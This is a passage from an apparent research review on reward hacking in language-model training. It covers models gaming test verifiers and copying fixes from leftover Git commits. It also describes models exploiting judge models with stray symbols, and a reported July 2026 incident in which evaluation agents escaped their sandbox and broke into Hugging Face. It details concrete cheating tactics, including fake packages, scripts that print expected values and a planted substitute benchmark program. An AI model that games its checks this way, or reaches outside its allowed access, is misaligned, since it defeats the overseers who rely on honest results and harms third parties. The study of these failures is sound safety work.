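*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used 1,860 command-line tasks for agents, drawn from five collections. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) received each task's normal instructions plus a request to find shortcuts that would satisfy the verifier without solving the task. The models couldn't see the verifier's code.

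Some of the 4,848 attempts that the verifiers passed had solved the task properly, so a judge model reviewed them all and classed 3,632 (75%) as cheating. People checked the first 49 environments with at least one such attempt and found no false alarms. This check supports the count of exploitable environments better than the count of cheating attempts, and it doesn't measure how many cheats the judge missed.

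The cheating attempts came from 409 environments, 22% of the tasks. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers often use to compare leading models, 47 of 89 tasks were exploitable. BenchJack had passed nearly every task in Terminal Bench, probably because it could study the grader and build one exploit for the whole benchmark, while these models attacked each task without seeing the grader.

Many tasks had several weaknesses. One required a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages and starting a dummy process with the expected names, and by replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that prints the three required values. Other cheats involved no tampering. For example, a script meant to diagnose disks ignored the diagnostic data and judged each disk's health from names such as "failing_hdd".

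Zeng and colleagues also tested some newer models on 102 selected Terminal Bench tasks before repairing the tasks, allowing three attempts at each. When told to cheat but given no other help, Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 87.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 68.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 37.3%. When the models could read the verifier's code, the rates rose to between 95.1% and 100%. Gemini therefore failed on most tasks without the code because it didn't know what the verifier checked. A policy in training usually can't read that code, but every reward gives it some information about what the code accepts.

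### Answers left in repository history

Most coding tasks come from bugs that somebody has already fixed, so the project's later history contains the fix. Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, stores each version as a commit. A developer usually makes a task by copying the whole repository and moving it back to the commit before the fix.

Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that moving a repository to an older commit, or deleting the branch that held the later ones, can leave the bug's fix in the repository. These steps change which commits Git points to but don't delete any. The later commits stay in Git's storage until a cleanup removes them, and by default a cleanup keeps recent commits and any listed in Git's record of past positions (the reflog). An agent can list the leftover commits, find one whose message matches the bug report and copy the fix.

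*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reports that the model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from the commit history. Unlike the code submitted in the SWE-bench exploit, the copied code is correct, so more hidden tests wouldn't expose the copying, and neither would running the tests in a separate container.

Gui tested whether models look for such answers without any suggestion that they should. The 20 tasks came from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Gui removed the later commits, blocked the network and made the files read-only, so there was no answer to find. Eight models attempted each task three times, and nearly all the models searched for the answer on at least some tasks. They looked for later commits, examined Git's raw storage, or searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code. In one run,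 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository.

The models varied widely. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one such attempt on nine. Kimi K2.7 did so on only one, a task about build settings, where it looked up installed packages. Gui considers this ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested as a baseline, also looked up installed packages on that task and made no attempts on the other 19. More models tended to make attempts on harder tasks.

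These results measure attempts rather than successes, and the classification is rather strict. Listing the system's source code and library folders counts in the most serious category, although a programmer might do it for innocent reasons. Gui thinks models learned to search this way in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment tested finished models, so it can't show where the habit came from.

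### Chances to cheat that researchers planted

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems in folders that also contained test cases and the script that ran them. An agent could write a real solution, copy the expected answers into its code or edit the script. The researchers didn't suggest cheating, and they held back up to ten tests per problem to help detect it.

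Cheating was rare on the 145 clear problems. OpenAI's Codex cheated on 0.7%, Anthropic's Claude Code on 2.1% and Google's Gemini CLI on 0.7%. Gabor and colleagues separately counted another 20.7% of Claude Code's solutions as heuristics that could pass some tests but didn't solve the problem in general. The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. Codex copied expected answers into its solutions on four of these problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that tests no honest solution can pass encourage cheating.

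The held-back tests missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed all of them. The judge models GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, making no mistakes on the clear problems, though the researchers had only 12 examples of cheating to test them on.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted specific flaws and automatically recorded when a model used one, which removed the need for a judge. The models played text games such as Wordle with access to a simulated file system. In some games, the file system held a hidden file with the answer, or game code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, it held the opponent's instructions and a file whose contents went directly into the opponent's prompt.

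On average, the 12 models opened the hidden answer in 12.7% of runs, exploited the bug in 34.8%, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% and tried to alter the opponent's prompt in 3.8%. A model that avoided one flaw could still exploit another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden answer but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. Models generally cheated more on harder games, and an explicit ban reduced cheating but didn't end it. In a separate test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

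Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic tasks from a revised version of Terminal Bench. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded any access to them. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model opened or changed these files.

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
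|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

A developer who doesn't know about a flaw can give only the general warning, so the middle column is the more realistic test of prompting as a defence. The warning roughly halved access for four of the models but didn't reduce it for Gemini.

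The figures in the no-warning column need caution because a note in the folder said the files were reference solutions and tests but didn't forbid reading them. A broad search that happened to open the files would presumably count too. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The monitoring also missed any cheating that didn't involve the planted files.

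Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of these models, all but Gemini, on EvilGenie and found cheating in at most 2% of cases. The same models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what made cheating possible and whether an honest solution could have passed.

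### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Even a fully isolated grader with no leaked answers can reward bad code if its tests check too little. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that passed the tests on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug. The models saw the bug report, the tests and usually the first 30 lines of the official fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the official fix on the same extra inputs and counted a task as exploitable if the results differed.

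| Attacking model | Tasks where tests accepted a differing patch | Tasks where the difference affected an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column gives the safer estimate, because two valid fixes can behave differently on inputs that the bug report never mentions. The bottom row is closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the official fix. Rajan would have overcounted exploits without the comparison, because 31% of the supposed exploits that the attacking model wrote without seeing the official fix turned out to be that fix. All 49 tasks came from just two projects, so the rates may not hold for other projects.

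Rajan also examined training data. SWE-smith, a set of coding tasks made by inserting bugs into real projects, comes with 5,016 recorded solutions that its developers used to fine-tune a coding agent. They had kept each solution because it passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed these differences and judged many harmless, which left 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes that had passed the tests. Two other public sets had lower rates, 5.4% for R2E-Gym and 2.3% for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Models made all of these judgements, with no human labels.

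The agents that wrote these solutions were working on ordinary tasks, so the solutions are evidence about unprompted behaviour. Much of that behaviour looks like error rather than cheating. For example, one patch loaded only 400 of the 589 modules it should have. Other solutions are hard to explain as mistakes. One made an exception for the exact path that the test checked, and another recognized the test's random numbers and returned prepared answers.

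These percentages give the share of accepted patches that were wrong, whereas the false positive rate $f$ is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. If the tests accept 95% of correct patches and 6.9% of accepted patches are wrong, $f$ is about 7% when the policy writes a correct patch half the time and about 0.8% when it does so only a tenth of the time. Even an $f$ of 0.8% could matter if the policy can reproduce whatever got the wrong patches accepted.

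Tests can also reject correct code. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. If a training task's tests reject every honest solution, as some of EvilGenie's faulty tests nearly do, GRPO can reinforce only attempts that cheat.

### From benchmarks to training environments

Coding benchmarks and public training environments tend to have the same kinds of flaw. They often share a format, with a repository snapshot, a bug report and hidden tests, and developers build both from the same sort of project history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied fixes from Git history, or from leftover copies of the code, both during training and on two benchmarks. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model across 147 environments, and the reward hacks they describe include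 leaked references and solutions recoverable from the environment. In the 1,860-task audit, 238 of the 409 exploitable environments came from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks for terminal agents.

The rates from these audits don't carry over easily to other environments. Developers can repair an environment before they train on it, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes one team removing later Git history before collecting any training data. Benchmarks also change. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack each task in some newer benchmarks at least twice, once seeing only what an agent normally sees and once also seeing the tests. It found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 but only 2 of 62 from Terminal Bench 4.1. More attempts would probably find more. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can say how their private environments compare.

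A cheating rate that looks negligible on a benchmark can matter more in training, because a policy may make millions of attempts and GRPO reinforces the ones that pass.

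## Training runs in which the model exploited its verifier

Only a training run can show whether a policy will find a flaw that an audit has revealed in its grader. To measure the damage, researchers need a separate quality metric that is not part of the reward. If the reward rises while that metric stalls or falls, the policy is reward hacking.

In the runs below, the verifier was weak from the start, and no attacker planted false material in a source. The runs therefore cover only the step from a wrong verdict to a changed model, which the fact-checking experiments left out. Two projects come close to covering the full path from a poisoned source to a changed model because they trained policies with verifiers that read web pages, but nobody had poisoned the pages. Another experiment used a verifier with an outdated rulebook.

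### Policies and verifiers that use tools

In *Gaia2*, the policy that filled its tool calls with code was working on a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and chat apps. The verifier compares each action that changes something on the phone with a reference list. Fixed rules check details such as an email's ID, and a judge model compares free text. Search tasks involve answering a question about the data on the phone, and the only action they require the verifier to check is the message that gives the user the answer. The reward for these tasks therefore depended almost entirely on the judge model's assessment of that message.

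In the published example, the policy had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It wrote that it had counted the events, but gave a long string of nested conditions in a template language instead of the name. The judge accepted the message even though it contained no answer.

The developers then added a check on message style that works for any task, and this stopped the exploit in later experiments. The finished verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. But the recordings came from agents attempting the benchmark, not from a policy training against this verifier, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would handle a new exploit. *Gaia2* doesn't give the policy's size, the number of training steps or the share of false acceptances for the original experiment, so it establishes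 that the exploit happened but not how much harm it did.

A policy can also misuse tools while the verifier's verdict stays correct. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes "tool-call hacking" in agents that answer questions with search tools. The usual reward checks the format of the tool calls and whether the final answer is correct. An agent can satisfy both checks by calling a tool, ignoring the results and answering from memory.

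Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train an existing design, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. The trained agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages, so it rarely read beyond the search snippets. Heavy use of one tool could be sensible, but the team also found more direct evidence of a problem. When they replaced a tool's reply with the single word "content", the agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step. They say they saw this consistently, but they give only one example and no rate.

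The paper's remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, gives every retrieved item an ID. Before each new step, the policy must label the last results helpful or unhelpful and, if helpful, cite the items it used. Part of the reward checks that these citations are valid. Another part tests whether the label depends on the evidence. If the label was "helpful", the system swaps the cited text for unrelated text and rewards a drop in the policy's confidence that the results helped. If the label was "unhelpful", the system inserts a plausible passage and rewards a rise in that confidence. A judge model supplies the rest of the reward, mainly by scoring whether the cited evidence supports the answer early in training and whether the answer is correct later on.

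With the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, Proof-of-Use answered 4 to 11 percentage points more questions correctly than the retrained DeepResearcher on each of seven question sets, according to a judge model. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score on a set of biomedical questions from 38.9 to 31.8, but lowered Proof-of-Use's only from 45.6 to 43.9. The new rewards may not explain the whole improvement, because Proof-of-Use was first fine-tuned on demonstrations that GPT-5 had written. But the model with that fine-tuning alone did worse than both trained agents on all seven sets.

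Tool-call hacking could also arise in verifiers, because developers use similar methods to train judges such as OpenRM to use tools. A judge that learned it would appear to check its sources but would decide from memory. One way to detect this would be to swap the evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

### True facts that don't answer the question

A policy can also raise a factuality reward that searches the web by making statements that are true and well supported but irrelevant to the prompt. In an early run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, one prompt was a question about who Leon Wildes is. The policy replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney and that details weren't readily available, then added a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

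They measured this effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of their three reward terms, each for one pass through about 4,000 prompts. GPT-4o, which was not used in the reward, compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. In the table, precision is the share of claims supported by the web.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported facts per answer | GPT-4o preferred the trained model |
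|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% (by definition) |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision produced the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest, though no human checked the results. A reward term meant to stop the policy from dropping detail made the problem worse, because irrelevant facts count as detail. The team also warns that rewarding precision alone can lead to short answers with few facts, but in this comparison the number of supported facts rose. For their main model, they removed the detail term and kept precision and relevance.

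Chen, Asai and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained Qwen3-8B with a VeriScore reward. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. It had learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to make broad statements that are hard to get wrong. When trained with their all-or-nothing reward, Binary RAR, the model scored 53.9.

With binary RAR, a policy can earn reward by writing very short answers, which contain little that the stored pages could contradict. In one comparison, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was 0.001. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this. The main 8-billion-parameter model used the lower setting without losing much helpfulness, so the safe value probably depends on the model. Its biographies still shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the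 number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The team also tried rewards that fell between the two designs, and the policy exploited those as well. One rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, and the policy began producing facts that were less relevant. Another used the verifier's factuality rating from 0 to 10, and the policy picked up the writing style that the verifier rated highly.

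In most of these cases, the verifier could judge every fact correctly and still reward a bad answer. Cleaner sources wouldn't help, because the reward leaves out part of what users want.

### Strings that a judge accepts on many questions

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy that learned to answer maths questions with a single opening brace. Rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average because of differences in format, so a small judge model rechecked every answer the rules rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 57.3% on maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone.

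They then fine-tuned the judge to verify answers. On a fixed set of difficult cases, it accepted fewer wrong answers and recognized more right ones than before, but it was worse as a training reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the policy's true performance fell steeply. The team estimated true performance by having GPT-4o mark answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The policy had learned to output either a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, both of which the judge accepted. The best checkpoint reached only 55.6% on the benchmarks, and accuracy eventually collapsed.

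The team next tested 13 types of exploit directly on a range of judges. Fine-tuning had raised the judge's acceptance of answers that open with a misleading phrase from 21.7% to 35.0%. Larger judges usually accepted fewer exploits, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized for maths still accepted 12.0% on average. Judges that output a verdict without writing out any reasoning first were the safest. When the team trained a policy against one of these, xVerify-3B, the policy's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks.

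These direct tests don't predict training very well by themselves. The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, yet the policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases by also counting how often the policy tries each exploit. They define an exploit's exposure as the number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step. In their runs the policy writes 256 answers per step, so

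$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times p \times f$$

where $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that use the exploit and $f$ is the probability that the judge accepts it. An exploit that appears in one answer in a hundred and passes three times in four has an exposure of 1.92. That happens to be the lowest exposure at which any exploit took hold in the main runs.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in 300-step runs against seven judges. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, determined which answers were correct. On its own, the policy used the 14 known exploits in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the team added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates. They counted an exploit as having taken hold when the rate of wrong answers that used it and passed the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

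An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first to take hold was the exploit with the highest exposure. It was also the exploit the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the policy used most often in only two. Exposure is also consistent with the puzzling results of Huang and colleagues. Their fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original judge did so on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

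All 12 cases in which an exploit took hold were on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved about 17% of the time, rather than on easy ones, which it had solved 76% of the time. On the hard problems, an accepted exploit was often the only success in its group, and it received about 2.6 times the advantage it got on the easy ones.

The seeded exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which limits how far these results apply to ordinary training. Six smaller tests partly address this by using two exploits each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which exploit would take hold first. But in some runs an exploit that the judge accepted more often later displaced the first one, so a forecast made before training can miss the exploit that eventually dominates. The unseeded policy developed no exploits in 300 steps,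 whereas Huang and colleagues' larger policy found the brace exploit without seeding.

The same multiplication applies to a planted page, which can raise $f$ for one falsehood but usually not $p$.

### How much damage different flaws do

Huang and colleagues had to use another model's scores as ground truth, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports runs in which a program could score every answer exactly. The policy, which had 4 billion parameters, had to name the features of a request that led an access-control system to allow or block it.

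After fine-tuning, the policy had a true score of 0.731, where 1 is a perfect explanation. The researchers then trained it for 150 steps, using either the exact scorer or one of seven kinds of degraded verifier. When a table cell has two numbers, they come from separate runs. A step has no signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards | Steps with no signal |
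|---|---|---|
| Exact scorer | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Checks that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Checks that no important feature is missing | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 | 0 |
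| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Uses a rulebook with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 26 |

When a verifier checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, an explanation that names nearly all of them always passes. The policy learned to write such explanations. Late in training, one explanation named eight features when three had settled the decision. On new cases, this verifier gave the policy a score of 0.940, while the policy's true score was 0.667.

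Checking only the decision led to stagnation more than exploitation. The policy's decisions were already almost always right, so it learned nothing from most training steps, and its explanations gradually got slightly worse.

Random errors did as much harm as padding in these runs. The 15% misreading rate applied to each of ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading. A run at the same rate but with less protection against very large updates collapsed to a true score of 0.083.

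The incomplete rulebook is the closest these experiments come to a corrupted source. The verifier that used it scored the policy far too low, at 0.619 and 0.458 by the end of training, but the policy did about as well as with the exact scorer. The missing rule changed the scores but had little effect on how the explanations ranked against each other, and a group comparison depends mainly on that ranking. A verifier's average error can therefore be a poor guide to how much it damages the policy. The result is only weak evidence that training would withstand planted evidence, because an attacker would want to change the ranking.

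The researchers repeated the padding experiment with different software, a second model and several other changes. The padding verifier lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain why the drop was smaller. Both sets of runs suggest that, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrate answers do more harm than those that underrate them. Overrating did an estimated 2.3 times as much harm in the original runs and 3.2 times as much in the repeats, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

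Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a flaw already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and wrong programs often pass them. An extended version adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the extra ones, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Before running the experiment, Zhang fixed the analysis plan and set the largest acceptable loss at 1.5 percentage points.

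The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the strong ones, but the resulting policies were almost equally good. The policy trained on the strong tests scored 0.20 points higher on 292 new tasks graded with extra tests (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and that share stayed roughly level throughout training. Some of these programs failed only because the extra tests were faulty. Zhang examined all 2,821 failing programs and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong.

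The policy had an opportunity to exploit the verifier, but Zhang found no sign that it did. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests. On the task that wrongly gave out the most reward over time, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach new ones. Two other small models gave similar results, and a longer run of 800 steps showed no growth in exploitation either.

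The result applies to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and it averages over many tasks that had no leak. On the 47 new tasks whose original tests were weak, the policy trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse, but this analysis was unplanned, and the effect did not clearly appear in the other two models. Zhang also drew 16 programs per task from each untrained model. For all three models, among the programs that passed a task's original tests, the share that failed the extra tests predicted fairly well what share of the task's rewards would go to false positives during training.

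### Does training tolerate verifier errors or amplify them?

These results fit into a wider disagreement described in *Wrong the Same Way*. On one view, RLVR tolerates verifier errors, and any cheating in the trained model was already present before training. The evidence includes Zhang's comparison, the "rate, not fate" theory of Rad and colleagues, and experiments in which Plesner and colleagues (2026) flipped verdicts at random. According to Zhang, a 15% rate of such errors does little harm.

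The other view is that training makes cheating more common. In *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse*, systematic false acceptances held back some policies and ruined others. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning brought cheating back when the fine-tuning data contained only a small amount of it, which Lyu and colleagues put at about 1% of the examples. Helff and colleagues (2026) also found that models learned to game their verifiers during RLVR.

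Part of the disagreement comes from comparing random errors with repeatable ones. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors for each pass through the data, whereas a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Even random errors aren't always mild. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites an experiment on school maths problems in which randomly rejecting right answers did more damage than randomly accepting wrong ones.

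*Wrong the Same Way* proposes more specifically that the outcome depends on whether the same wrong answer earns a reward on many questions. The researchers tested this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. With 64 problems and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer without changing the verifier's error rate.

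Before training, about 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After 400 steps, the share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose it sometimes answers "37" to many of the problems. If the verifier accepts 37 on only one, the rejections on the others make 37 less likely everywhere, including on the problem where the verifier would accept it. If the verifier accepts 37 on every problem, each acceptance makes it more likely on the others. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer mattered.

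At these settings, the evidence for suppression is stronger than the evidence for amplification. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the ten runs ended anywhere between 2% and 56%, and the typical run ended slightly below its starting level. Amplification was clear at a higher learning rate, where the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. Across a wider set of runs, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in cheating, and the verifier's error rate explained 12%.

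The larger experiments fit this explanation fairly well, as the table shows, although they also differ in their tasks, models and training methods.

| Study | Policy and training | Mistake the verifier rewarded | Where it paid off | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, over 450 steps | A lone symbol or gibberish | Many questions | The exploit spread and accuracy collapsed |
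| Lyu and colleagues | 1.5 billion, 300 steps | Stock phrases and symbols | Many questions | An exploit took hold in 12 of 36 main runs |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | 4 billion, 150 steps | Naming nearly every feature | Nearly every case | Explanations grew padded and less accurate |
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5 billion, 400 steps | Wrong programs that pass a few tests | Particular tasks | No growth detected |

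A false page about one bridge causes a narrow mistake, since it can raise the policy's reward only on questions about that bridge. Training on other questions would suppress the answer "1931" only if the policy often gave that answer to them too, which seems unlikely for a specific date. If it doesn't, the earlier calculation for a single question would still apply, and the policy could learn the falsehood without becoming less truthful in general. A planted instruction that makes a judge approve anything would be more dangerous if the policy could quote it in many answers, because it would then work like the brace.

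The explanation also affects which flaws developers should repair first. In the multiplication experiment, repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. The more useful repairs targeted wrong answers that the model was already giving to many different problems.

### Habits that carry over to other tasks

A model may keep using an exploit outside the environment that rewarded it. In the access-control experiment, the model that padded its answers still named nearly every feature when tested on real security policies it had never seen. It found 96.5% of the important features, but only 70.2% of the features it named were important. It still had the highest overall score in the test, because naming nearly every feature happened to suit the real policies. Choosing a model by that score alone would therefore have meant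 choosing the one with the worst training.

Reward hacking can also lead to more serious misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied reward hacking in production training. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, they found that the hacking generalized into broader misalignment, beyond the tasks on which the model had learned to cheat.

Some verifier errors may not make a model more likely to misbehave in other ways. Zhang suggests that the effect depends on the rewarded behaviour being a form of cheating, which an honest but wrong program is not, though Zhang's experiment did not test this. If the suggestion is right, a policy that learns a false date from a planted page would pick up a false belief but not a wider tendency to misbehave, so it would carry less risk than a policy that learns to rewrite its own tests.

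Correcting the reward may not fully undo what the policy has learned. Zhang describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a model trained with an accurate reward cheated only 3% of the time but kept the ability to cheat.

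## Incidents reported by AI developers and evaluators

Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far to see whether models would cheat, but developers and evaluators have also reported cases that nobody set up. In the largest case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to help themselves pass.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

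OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server that did. They found previously unknown flaws in the server, used them to reach the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

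Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, when the company knew only that an AI agent was behind it. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. The evaluation organization METR then investigated at OpenAI's offices with Redwood Research, a safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server. About 700 joined the attack.

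The published accounts disagree about what the agents wanted. OpenAI's first statement described models taking test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and the same day *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported the incident as a hack to cheat on a test. The summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), similarly calls the intrusion an attempt to steal the solutions. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. It had better evidence on motive, because its roughly 1,300 transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from recovered logs. The first account isn't entirely wrong, though, because *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*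 (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' less common reasons.

The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out. Most of the agents already had their answers, because within four hours agents on the message board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right flag for any task. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag.

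The agents could make this mistake because they got no score while they worked. Training would probably have corrected it. If even a few attempts had submitted the flag to the same grader, they would have earned the full reward, and GRPO would have made that shortcut more common.

Faulty tasks contributed heavily to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The small *EvilGenie* sample suggested that tasks with no honest solution encourage cheating, and this incident suggests the same on a much larger scale.

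### Attempts to change the test

Some agents tried to alter the material the test depended on by building easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack. This is closer to source poisoning than stealing answers is. According to OpenAI's August technical report, starting on July 9 an agent got the package server to store a substitute under the name of a trusted benchmark program. If the evaluation had loaded the substitute, the agent could have controlled its own target and captured the flag there, and a grader that checked the flag correctly would still have accepted it. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ever ran the substitute.

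Other developers train and test models on datasets that Hugging Face hosts, so the damage could have spread further. Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It later reported in a timeline that the agents had accessed the contents of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark.

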